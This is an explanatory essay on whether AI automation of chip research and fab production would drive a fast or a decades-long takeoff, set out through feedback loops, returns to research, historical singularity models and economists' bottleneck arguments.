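# AI automation of chip research and chip manufacturing, and the case for a gradual takeoff over decades

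## How AI depends on chips, and how AI could improve them

Modern AI systems are programs that learn from data, and training and running them takes very large numbers of specialised computer chips. AI can also help people invent, design and manufacture chips. Better AI may therefore lead to better or more plentiful chips, which in turn allow better AI.

Researchers disagree about how fast AI and chips can improve each other during takeoff, the usual name for the period in which AI goes from a modest economic influence to driving most technical progress. Some expect progress to speed up gradually over decades, since chip factories, the machines inside them and the economy that pays for them all take time to grow. Others expect a slow start followed by explosive growth. Still others expect AI to improve its own software so fast that factories do not limit the pace of progress.

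### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its answers are good, and each answer from the finished model takes more calculation. Compute depends on the number and quality of a developer's chips.

Software matters too, because a better training method reaches the same ability with less compute. Forecasters therefore use a measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer with three times as many chips and software twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Tom Davidson based a well-known forecast of AI progress, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, on this measure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies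 the consequences of advanced AI, put the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, or sixteenfold growth in a year.

The single number doesn't show that a developer can copy a better algorithm onto all its existing chips within days, whereas manufacturers have to make better chips one wafer at a time.

### From a design to a data center

The leading designer of AI processors is Nvidia, an American company. It is "fabless", meaning that it owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing and gives a headcount of about 42,000, including 31,000 in research and development. Chip designers describe the circuits in code, use specialised software to turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches), and check the result at length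 because a mistake found after manufacture is expensive. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that the rush for AI chips has put design teams under pressure to cut this checking from years to months.

The layout then goes to another company, which needs a manufacturing process able to print it. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes chips only to its customers' designs. It did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). TSMC spends years developing each new process, which is in effect a very long recipe. Its annual report for 2025 describes how engineers set up a working baseline, raise the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), improve the transistors and the wiring between them, and test whether the chips last. The company's "2-nanometer" process reached volume production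 that year, while a later one, A14, was still at the baseline and yield stage. These names label generations of the process and, according to the Stanford review, no longer describe any physical distance on the chip.

Chipmakers print the pattern with machines from a third company, ASML of the Netherlands. A lithography machine shines light through or off a master pattern and projects a smaller image of it onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the cost of developing them at more than €6 billion over 17 years. Chipmakers use EUV machines for the most intricate layers and older machines, which print coarser patterns, for the rest.

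One exposure makes one pattern on one layer. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the full cycle, in which machines deposit a thin film of material, coat it, expose it to light, etch away the parts the pattern marks for removal, and in places fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The cycle then repeats on top of the previous layer. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometers, and going from design to mass production can take up to four months. Those four months must start from a finished design, given how long the design work itself takes.

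After the last layer, the manufacturer tests the chips and cuts the wafer apart with a diamond saw. A 300-millimeter wafer may hold thousands of small chips or a few dozen large ones. An AI processor also needs very fast memory close by, which is made in different factories because it requires a different manufacturing process. Nvidia buys this memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Advanced packaging then joins processors and memory side by side on a shared base, which shortens the distance data has to travel. Nvidia uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. Contractors assemble the packages into boards and racks. The Stanford review describes an Nvidia system in which one rack holds 72 processors and gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, about the average electricity use of 120 American homes. Only liquid cooling can remove that much heat.

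A shortage anywhere along this chain holds up the rest. If wafers are plentiful but memory is scarce, the industry can ship only as many AI processors as the memory allows. Economists call a slow or scarce input a bottleneck when it limits total output however abundant the other inputs become. Only some bottlenecks can be removed by thought alone. The Stanford review calls chip design primarily an intellectual task and fabrication primarily a physical one, done in factories that cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

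### Four ways for AI to improve AI

Forethought separates three feedback loops, according to which part of this system AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms, which yields better AI. For the loop to run by itself, AI would have to do the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies: inventing training methods, preparing data, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. All of this happens on computers the companies already own. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Smaller refinements to an existing model take less time.

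In the chip research loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing processes, so the same number of factories produces better chips. AI would have to do the thinking now done in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and their suppliers. Factories can make a new design for an existing process without being modified, but a new process requires changes to the factories that take months. In either case, it takes many more months to make enough of the new chips to matter relative to the stock already in use.

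This work is only partly virtual, although Forethought classes it as virtual. Much of process development consists of changing the recipe and measuring the effect on yield, so even if an AI model proposes the change, somebody still has to process the wafers. Forethought itself gives the need for physical experiments as one reason to expect chip research to be automated after software. Another is that much of the craft passes from master to apprentice inside a few firms, leaving little written material for a model to learn from.

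In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building more chip factories (fabs), and the additional chips allow more AI. Forethought's central case is very demanding because machines would mine and transport the raw materials, put up the buildings and operate the fabs. TSMC alone employs more than 90,000 people, and its equipment makers, chemical suppliers and builders employ many more. Each pass around the loop takes years because it includes building a fab.

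In the older and more familiar economic loop, AI raises output or revenue, and part of the proceeds pays for more chips and research. This can happen even if AI does no chip work. Revenue from a model that answers a bank's customer letters, for example, can pay human engineers at TSMC. Something like this is already under way, since NVIDIA's data center revenue reached $193.7 billion in its fiscal year 2026, 68 percent more than the year before. That figure is good evidence of demand for chips but weaker evidence that AI earned the money spent on them, because companies can also buy chips with investors' capital or profits from older businesses.

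The loops run at the same time and feed one another. For example, extra chips from a new factory allow more software experiments. The loops differ most in generation time, which is the time needed for one pass around the loop. This is the main reason people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree by decades about when.

### Returns to research

How much each pass adds matters as much as how long it takes. The literature measures this gain with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles.

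Suppose that AI does all chip research, and that chips twice as good let it do twice as much research a year. So far the world has done 100 units of research, and AI now does 100 units a year. After one year the total is 200, and doubling it again takes another 200.

If r is 1, chips are now twice as good, so AI does 200 units a year and the second doubling of research also takes a year. If r is 2, chip performance has doubled twice, so AI does 400 units a year. The second doubling then takes six months and the third takes three. If r is one half, chips are only 1.4 times as good, so the second doubling takes about 17 months and the third takes 24. In general, each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. A loop run by AI therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Chips still improve when r is one half, but at a falling rate.

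Relying on human researchers breaks the feedback loop, because better chips do not produce more researchers. If a fixed staff does 100 units of research a year, successive doublings of total research would take one year, two years and four years, whatever the value of r. To make steady progress, the industry has to keep hiring more researchers.

The arithmetic assumes that research responds to better chips at once, with no generation time. It also assumes that laboratories, test wafers and measuring equipment double along with the thinking; if only the thinking doubles, performance rises by less. Finally, it treats r as fixed, but r changes over time. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates that r is near 1 for software and above 1 for both chip loops, but predicts that it will fall below 1 in every case as the technology nears its physical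 limits, so any acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve.

### Exponential and explosive growth

Strictly, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In explosive growth, the rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Nvidia's data center sales would be growing exponentially if they rose 68 percent every year. An economy whose growth rate rose from 1 percent to 2 and then to 4 would be growing explosively, even though it would still be growing far more slowly than Nvidia's sales.

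Forethought uses a numerical example to show how reinvestment can produce either constant or accelerating growth. An economy has 200 units of inputs, such as machines and labour, makes 20 units of output, and reinvests a tenth of it. Inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 percent. If output has doubled to 40 by the time inputs reach 400, reinvesting a tenth adds 4 units, and growth is still 1 percent. If output has instead quadrupled to 80, the same share adds 8 units, and growth is 2 percent. If output then quadruples again to 320 as inputs double to 800, growth reaches 4 percent.

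Human population followed the second pattern for a long time. According to Forethought, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people meant more farmers and also more people to think of better ways of farming. The acceleration has ended, and population now grows more slowly than in the 1960s.

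### What counts as gradual

In a gradual takeoff, each stage visibly changes the economy before the next arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". World output must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output now grows by around 3 percent a year and takes over two decades to double. In a takeoff that passes the test, people would therefore live through several years of growth far beyond anything in modern experience before growth became even faster.

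This is a modest requirement by historical standards. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, from AI Impacts, which collects evidence for AI forecasting, looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and none since. Estimates of output that early are rough.

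A takeoff can meet Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff and still be over within a few years. The discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a calculation that shows how. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year, and AI adds its own output, which triples annually. When AI reaches 100 units, total output is 200. A year later AI produces 300 units and the total is 400, the first doubling within a single year. Four years before AI matched the human workers, it produced little more than 1 unit and the total was about 101. Output therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in the human part would complete the doubling. This economy would meet the criterion, yet go from almost no visible effect of AI to 100 percent annual growth in five years.

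In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years "moderate", so the five-year case is slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Davidson's forecast for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate as about three years and compares that takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

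"Gradual" and "over decades" are therefore separate claims, and the second needs its own evidence. If the growth rate of the world economy started at 3 percent and doubled every ten years, it would pass 19 percent after about 27 years and reach 100 percent after about 50. Both this path and the five-year one meet Christiano's test.

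## The original argument about machines that speed up Moore's law, and the limit set by generation time

The idea that AI could speed up chip progress is about four decades old. It starts from Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Later writers often use the term for the doubling of computing power, or of the computing power a dollar buys, and put the interval at anywhere from 18 months to four years.

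Human engineers produced those doublings without their brains getting faster. An AI that did the same research would run on the chips it was improving, so each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of the research. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

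### Solomonoff's equations

That series is a simplified form of a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, followed two quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set at 1. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Two equations link them:

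dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by as many machine researchers as the budget R will buy. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years, which makes further machine researchers cheaper, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget.

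Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for infinity only about five times as long. If the first year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices, infinity comes after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½.

Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million. He put the computer science community at 10,000 people, so hardware to match it would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and a budget of $10 million a year would then lead to the "infinity point" 11 years later, or around 2036. He assumed that somebody had already written a program with human ability.

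He did not expect infinite growth. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so until then only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

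Another assumption got less attention. Solomonoff's equations include no delay for building factories, so money immediately buys working researchers and a discovery immediately lowers the price of computing.

### Moravec's weaker assumptions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how much of the argument would hold under less generous assumptions. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with the generous case, in which every fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge in proportion to their speed, computing speed follows the ordinary law for a long time, then grows faster until it reaches a singularity, a date at which it becomes infinite. In his equation, the singularity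 comes one ordinary doubling time after the computers' contribution equals that of the people, which is two years if Moore's law doubles speed every two years.

Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He assumed instead that the power of each computer grows only in proportion to knowledge. If the number of computers grows in the same way, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and there is still a singularity. Growth is exponential, with no singularity, if total power grows only in proportion to knowledge.

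Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the dividing line between exponential growth and a singularity. He made the growth of computing power proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher exponent gives a singularity, which comes later the closer the exponent is to 1.

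Weak feedback can spread the acceleration over decades even if no step in the loop takes any time. Suppose computing power starts out doubling every two years. With an exponent of 2, each doubling of computing power also doubles the growth rate, and the singularity comes after about three years. (The simple series gives four years because its researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling.) With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7 percent, and the singularity is 29 years away. With an exponent of 1.01, it is almost 290 years away.

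### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom the public most associates with the word "singularity", rejected the idea of a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he works through equations much like Moravec's and objects that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so that growth is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

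Kurzweil derived it in two ways. In the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and spending on computing grows exponentially. The acceleration comes from the rising spending, which Kurzweil assumed rather than derived, so this version depends on the economic loop more than on machines that design better machines. In the second, the value of each addition to knowledge is proportional to the logarithm of the existing stock, much as a new member gains a little more from joining a larger network. Each doubling of knowledge then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in Moravec's singular cases each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor.

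His evidence was historical. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. These figures fit a rising growth rate, but they don't show that his formula is the right one, because a curve with a singularity far in the future would have looked much the same over one century.

### Yudkowsky and the faster engineers

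The four-year version of the argument appears in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that computing power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, and would therefore become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that the difficulty of becoming smarter might grow so quickly that even smarter minds would take longer over each step. Hanson (1996) replied under the same subject line that computing power is not smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

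In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the example with a first doubling of 18 months, so that computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He said that readers need not accept this as a quantitative estimate. His qualitative claim was that Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers solved a series of problems, so faster engineers should solve them sooner. For progress to stay on the old schedule, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AI began to design them, and he saw no reason to expect this coincidence.

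He had once raised this with Kurzweil, whose graph showed the same Moore's law continuing long after a $1,000 computer had passed the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the problems might get harder as fast as the minds improved. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument.

Hanson's demand is still fair, because people did not produce each doubling with a fixed amount of research. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Intel had spent exponentially more researcher-hours and money on successive generations of processors, but said that computing power had doubled faster than the spending. This puts r, the returns to research, above 1, so a loop without delays would accelerate, though less quickly than in the four-year series.

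By 2013, however, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought that better algorithms would matter more, and that an AI short of computing power would spread onto existing machines before it waited for a new generation of chips. He also thought that chip factories like Intel's returned the investment too slowly to be worth using while anything faster was available. His own example had left out the delay that made him consider the chip loop too slow to matter much.

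### Ord's theorem

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, put that delay at the centre of his analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from the fact that feedback loops work in rounds. Engineers have to design, make and install a chip before it can help with the next one. Equations like Solomonoff's and Moravec's assume that every improvement affects further progress immediately. Ord instead tracks the gain from each pass around the loop and how long each pass takes (the generation time).

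Ord's theorem gives two conditions that must both hold for a singularity. First, the generation times of an infinite series of passes must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race. Second, the gains from those passes must add up without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes can finish before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite. If infinitely many passes can finish before some date, their gains can add up to more than any fixed level, even if each gain is smaller than the last.

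One of Ord's examples shows how much it matters whether improvement comes in separate passes or continuously. Each pass adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five passes, and after ten it has more than 200 digits. If each pass takes a year, the level remains finite in every year. If the same rule acts continuously, with no wait between passes, the level becomes infinite after exactly one year.

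A minimum generation time of any length, even a second, therefore rules out a singularity. Without a minimum, the passes must still shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. Suppose the first pass takes two years and the chips of the nth generation are n times as fast as those of the first. The passes then take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the first three passes take two years, six months and less than three months, and the total for all passes is about 3.3 years. Ord credits Moravec with finding that the boundary between a finite and an infinite total lies only slightly above the first case.

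Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in a pass. If annual passes bring one, two, four and then eight doublings, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, while the generation time stays at a year. A falling doubling time therefore means that growth is faster than exponential, but not that a singularity is approaching. Ord makes the same point about a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under earlier models, this growth would be the start of a curve with a vertical asymptote, but if the pattern continues, the curve has no such asymptote.

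*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached a matching result with continuous equations for AI that does software research. With illustrative values and no delay, the model reaches infinity in about 17 months. Any fixed delay before improvements go into use prevents this, and growth becomes roughly double exponential, the shape Kurzweil preferred for other reasons. In the long run, doubling the delay makes growth take about twice as long.

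As Ord says, probably nobody in the field expects an infinite outcome, so the theorem's practical use is to identify what could end an acceleration early. He considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely limit. If each generation improves the technology by a constant percentage, growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up while AI shortens the generations, and then settles at a new, faster exponential rate once they can get no shorter. Later it levels off as the technology nears its limits.

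That new rate depends on how long each loop takes. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program steering it, to months for better training methods and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. He also warns that a minimum loop time is not reassuring, because if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

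### Twenty doublings with a minimum time

A million-fold gain in chip speed illustrates the effect of a floor. It requires about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576), which would take 40 years at a steady two years each.

In the original series, the first twenty doublings take four years less two minutes. The tenth takes a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. Somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a complete generation of chips in those two minutes, but manufacturing alone can now take months.

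If each pass brings one doubling and no pass can take less than a year, the first doubling takes two years and the other 19 take one year each. The million-fold gain then takes 2 + 19 = 21 years. With a minimum of six months, it takes 2 + 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 12 years. With a minimum of three months, it takes a little under eight.

In the 21-year case, the AI finishes with chips a million times faster than those it started with, yet the twentieth doubling takes as long as the second because faster thinking doesn't shorten the minimum generation time. Cutting that minimum from a year to six months would save nine years, whereas making the AI even faster would save none. The chip loop could therefore take decades even with extremely capable AI, provided that the minimum is about a year and each pass brings only about one doubling.

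The example is too generous because it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, and the series without a minimum adds up to 6.8 years instead of four. If r is 1, the pace never changes and the 20 doublings take 40 years again. With a one-year minimum, an r of 2 raises the total only from 21 years to 21.4, because the AI would still finish the research for most doublings in less than a year.

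The example may be too pessimistic, because researchers could use that spare time to aim for a bigger step. If each pass brought two doublings, the million-fold gain would take ten passes, or 2 + 9 = 11 years with a one-year minimum. With five doublings per pass, it would take five years. Chipmakers also overlap their work, as TSMC does with its 2-nanometer and A14 processes, so the gap between generations can be shorter than the time each one takes to develop.

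Researchers can take larger steps when they can work out more before seeing the next results. Yudkowsky observed that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that thought limits them more than equipment does. But telescopes and particle accelerators are in constant use, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly gain little. Chip research includes both kinds of work. An AI can compare millions of circuit layouts in simulation without making any of them, but it has to wait for a test wafer to be made when a new manufacturing step can't be simulated reliably.

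## The view that takeoff takes decades because AI grows with the whole economy

Faster thinking can't shorten the wait for a test wafer, and some economists and forecasters expect similar waits throughout the economy. They argue that better AI needs more chips, power stations, experience of real work and paying customers, which only a growing economy can supply. They conclude that AI will improve over decades, at about the pace the economy can absorb and pay for it. Several of them still expect growth to become very fast eventually.

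### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1996, argued for smooth progress in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part relies on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only a little, and further improvements to the same part add less and less. Most of these small gains come from people who build and use things, so a technology improves as its use spreads. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other system people have made, so Hanson expected it to improve most smoothly of all. Between 1950 and 2003 world output grew fairly steadily, and no single technology had much visible effect on the figures.

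If improvements come from so many places, it will be hard for one project to get far ahead of the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating this in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve its own system fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected any such project to keep depending on innovations made elsewhere.

Smooth progress within an era did not rule out a sudden shift to a faster one. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters and every 900 years among farmers, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each switch multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. He wrote that another switch of this size would make the economy double every week to month, although dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months.

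Hanson thought that only a replacement for human labour could have such an effect, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Manufacturing accounts for less than a tenth of American output, so even a revolution in manufacturing would not be enough. He pictured the tasks people do as land, and machine ability as a rising sea. For centuries the sea has crept up a slope as machines gradually took over tasks, but if many human jobs lie on one wide plateau, a small further rise in ability would let machines do them all.

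The resulting takeoff would be short. Hanson wrote that if it resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. If the growth rate climbed from 5 percent to 100 percent over those three years, multiplying by the same factor each year, output would rise by only about 70 percent in the four years before the first annual doubling, so this path would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Hanson's article supports the claim that many firms will share in AI progress, but not the claim that takeoff will last decades.

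Hanson did expect a long wait before the switch to fast growth. A 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* uses historical trends to place the switch about 150 years away, and one comparison in the 2008 article points to around 2075. He treated these forecasts as tentative. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the magazine had printed a bolder opening than the one in his last draft, which said only that such a change "may" come.

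Hanson guessed that the best chance of human-level AI within a century was to copy a human brain in software, but developers have come much closer by training models on data. A copied brain would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so he expected AI to become able to do many human jobs at about the same time. Trained models are far better at some tasks than at others, so they may become able to do different jobs at different times. That makes a more gradual takeoff somewhat more likely than his article implied.

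### Compute and data from a growing economy

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, has made the most detailed recent case for long timescales. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning the jobs people can do from home, and a 30 percent chance that this happens within ten years. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which builds simulated offices where AI agents practise computer work. Both expect full automation of such work to take 20 to 30 years, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

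Erdil estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and asked when Nvidia's sales would reach that level. If sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 they had grown linearly, adding about $20 billion in annualised revenue every quarter, and at that pace they would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time sales double. He pointed to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

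Erdil's straight line fit well for at least another year. It implies that Nvidia's data center sales would rise by $80 billion in fiscal 2026, and they rose by about $78 billion. If sales kept growing at that year's 68 percent, they would reach $20 trillion in about nine years. If the growth rate instead fell by 30 percent with every doubling, they would take nearly 30 years. Most of the disagreement about dates under this method therefore comes from the assumed slowdown. The $20 trillion target is also debatable, because competition could push the price of AI labour far below human wages. AI could then do all remote work for much less.

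Erdil also compared chips with brains, assuming that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second and that AI will at first be no better than a brain at turning calculation into economic value. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, roughly 1/2,000 of his estimate for all human brains. If the price of computing kept falling on trend for 20 years and the world then spent $10 trillion a year on it, AI would have about ten times the computing power of humanity. The stock of computing power would have to double about every 16 months to reach that level. At that pace, an error of a factor of ten in the estimate for the brain would change the date AI reached it by four or five years.

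His evidence that AI was no more efficient than people came from revenue. The industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip (the H100 was then Nvidia's standard data center processor). This is close to world output per person, and revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since the release of ChatGPT even though the models had become far more capable.

Better software could make up for scarce chips, but Erdil doubts that the software loop can get far on its own, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments and many important discoveries work only at large scale. He conceded these arguments were "not very strong", and gave a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within the decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He finds a broader explosion quite plausible, because an economy automated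 by AI could expand chips, data and research together. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American growth above 5 percent a year as 2055 to 2060.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) later extended the point about data. It argued that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that in most fields only slow and expensive work in the real world provides that supply. If so, AI that automates AI research would become excellent at that research without becoming equally good at, say, running a chip factory. The argument is weaker for work that a computer can simulate well, such as circuit design.

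### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus more on the users of AI. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Organisations have to test a product, retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators, and a more capable model shortens only some of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods advance quickly.

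Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and gained little until they redesigned their buildings and workflow. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, noted that American factories completed the change only in the 1940s, about sixty years after the first public power stations.

AI needs less new equipment at the user's end because it reaches people through computers they already own. Slow adoption mainly holds back the economic loop, which depends on thousands of organisations buying AI and earning something from it. The software loop needs only the AI developers to adopt their own product, and the chip research loop needs a few dozen firms to adopt AI, all of which already employ many programmers and engineers. A hospital that takes ten years to change its records system delays these two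 loops only by spending less on AI in the meantime.

### Weak links

Economists have a more general reason for expecting slow effects. When a product needs many tasks, the worst-performed task can limit the value of all the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, uses the space shuttle Challenger to explain these "weak links". The shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although nearly everything else on board was working.

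Jones points out that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones (2026) concluded in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

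Charles Jones built this idea into a 2019 model of AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The model also allowed explosive growth if AI did all the work of producing goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect even when it automates research. Coey (2026) traced much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to this one assumption in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

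### When half the work becomes free

Suppose a laboratory develops steps in chip manufacturing. It has ten analysts and ten technicians, every project needs equal amounts of work from each group, and together they finish 100 projects a year. An AI then takes over all the analysis and does it instantly and for free.

The laboratory still finishes 100 projects a year if the analysts cannot do the technicians' work, and 200 if they can, because it then has 20 technicians. These totals stay the same even if the AI becomes a thousand times better.

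Now suppose the laboratory could get the same answer from either analysis or testing, as it could if a simulation fully replaced a test wafer. It would no longer need the technicians, and free analysis would let it finish as many projects as it likes.

Most real work lies between these extremes. Economists describe the range with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. When σ is 1 or higher, doing an unlimited amount of one task can raise output without limit.

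Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derived a formula for the gain when tasks that account for a share s of total cost become free:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, so it applies to a laboratory whose analysts sit idle. If the analysts retrain to do those other tasks, twice as many people do them and output doubles again.

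| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Projects a year if the analysts sit idle | Projects a year if they become technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

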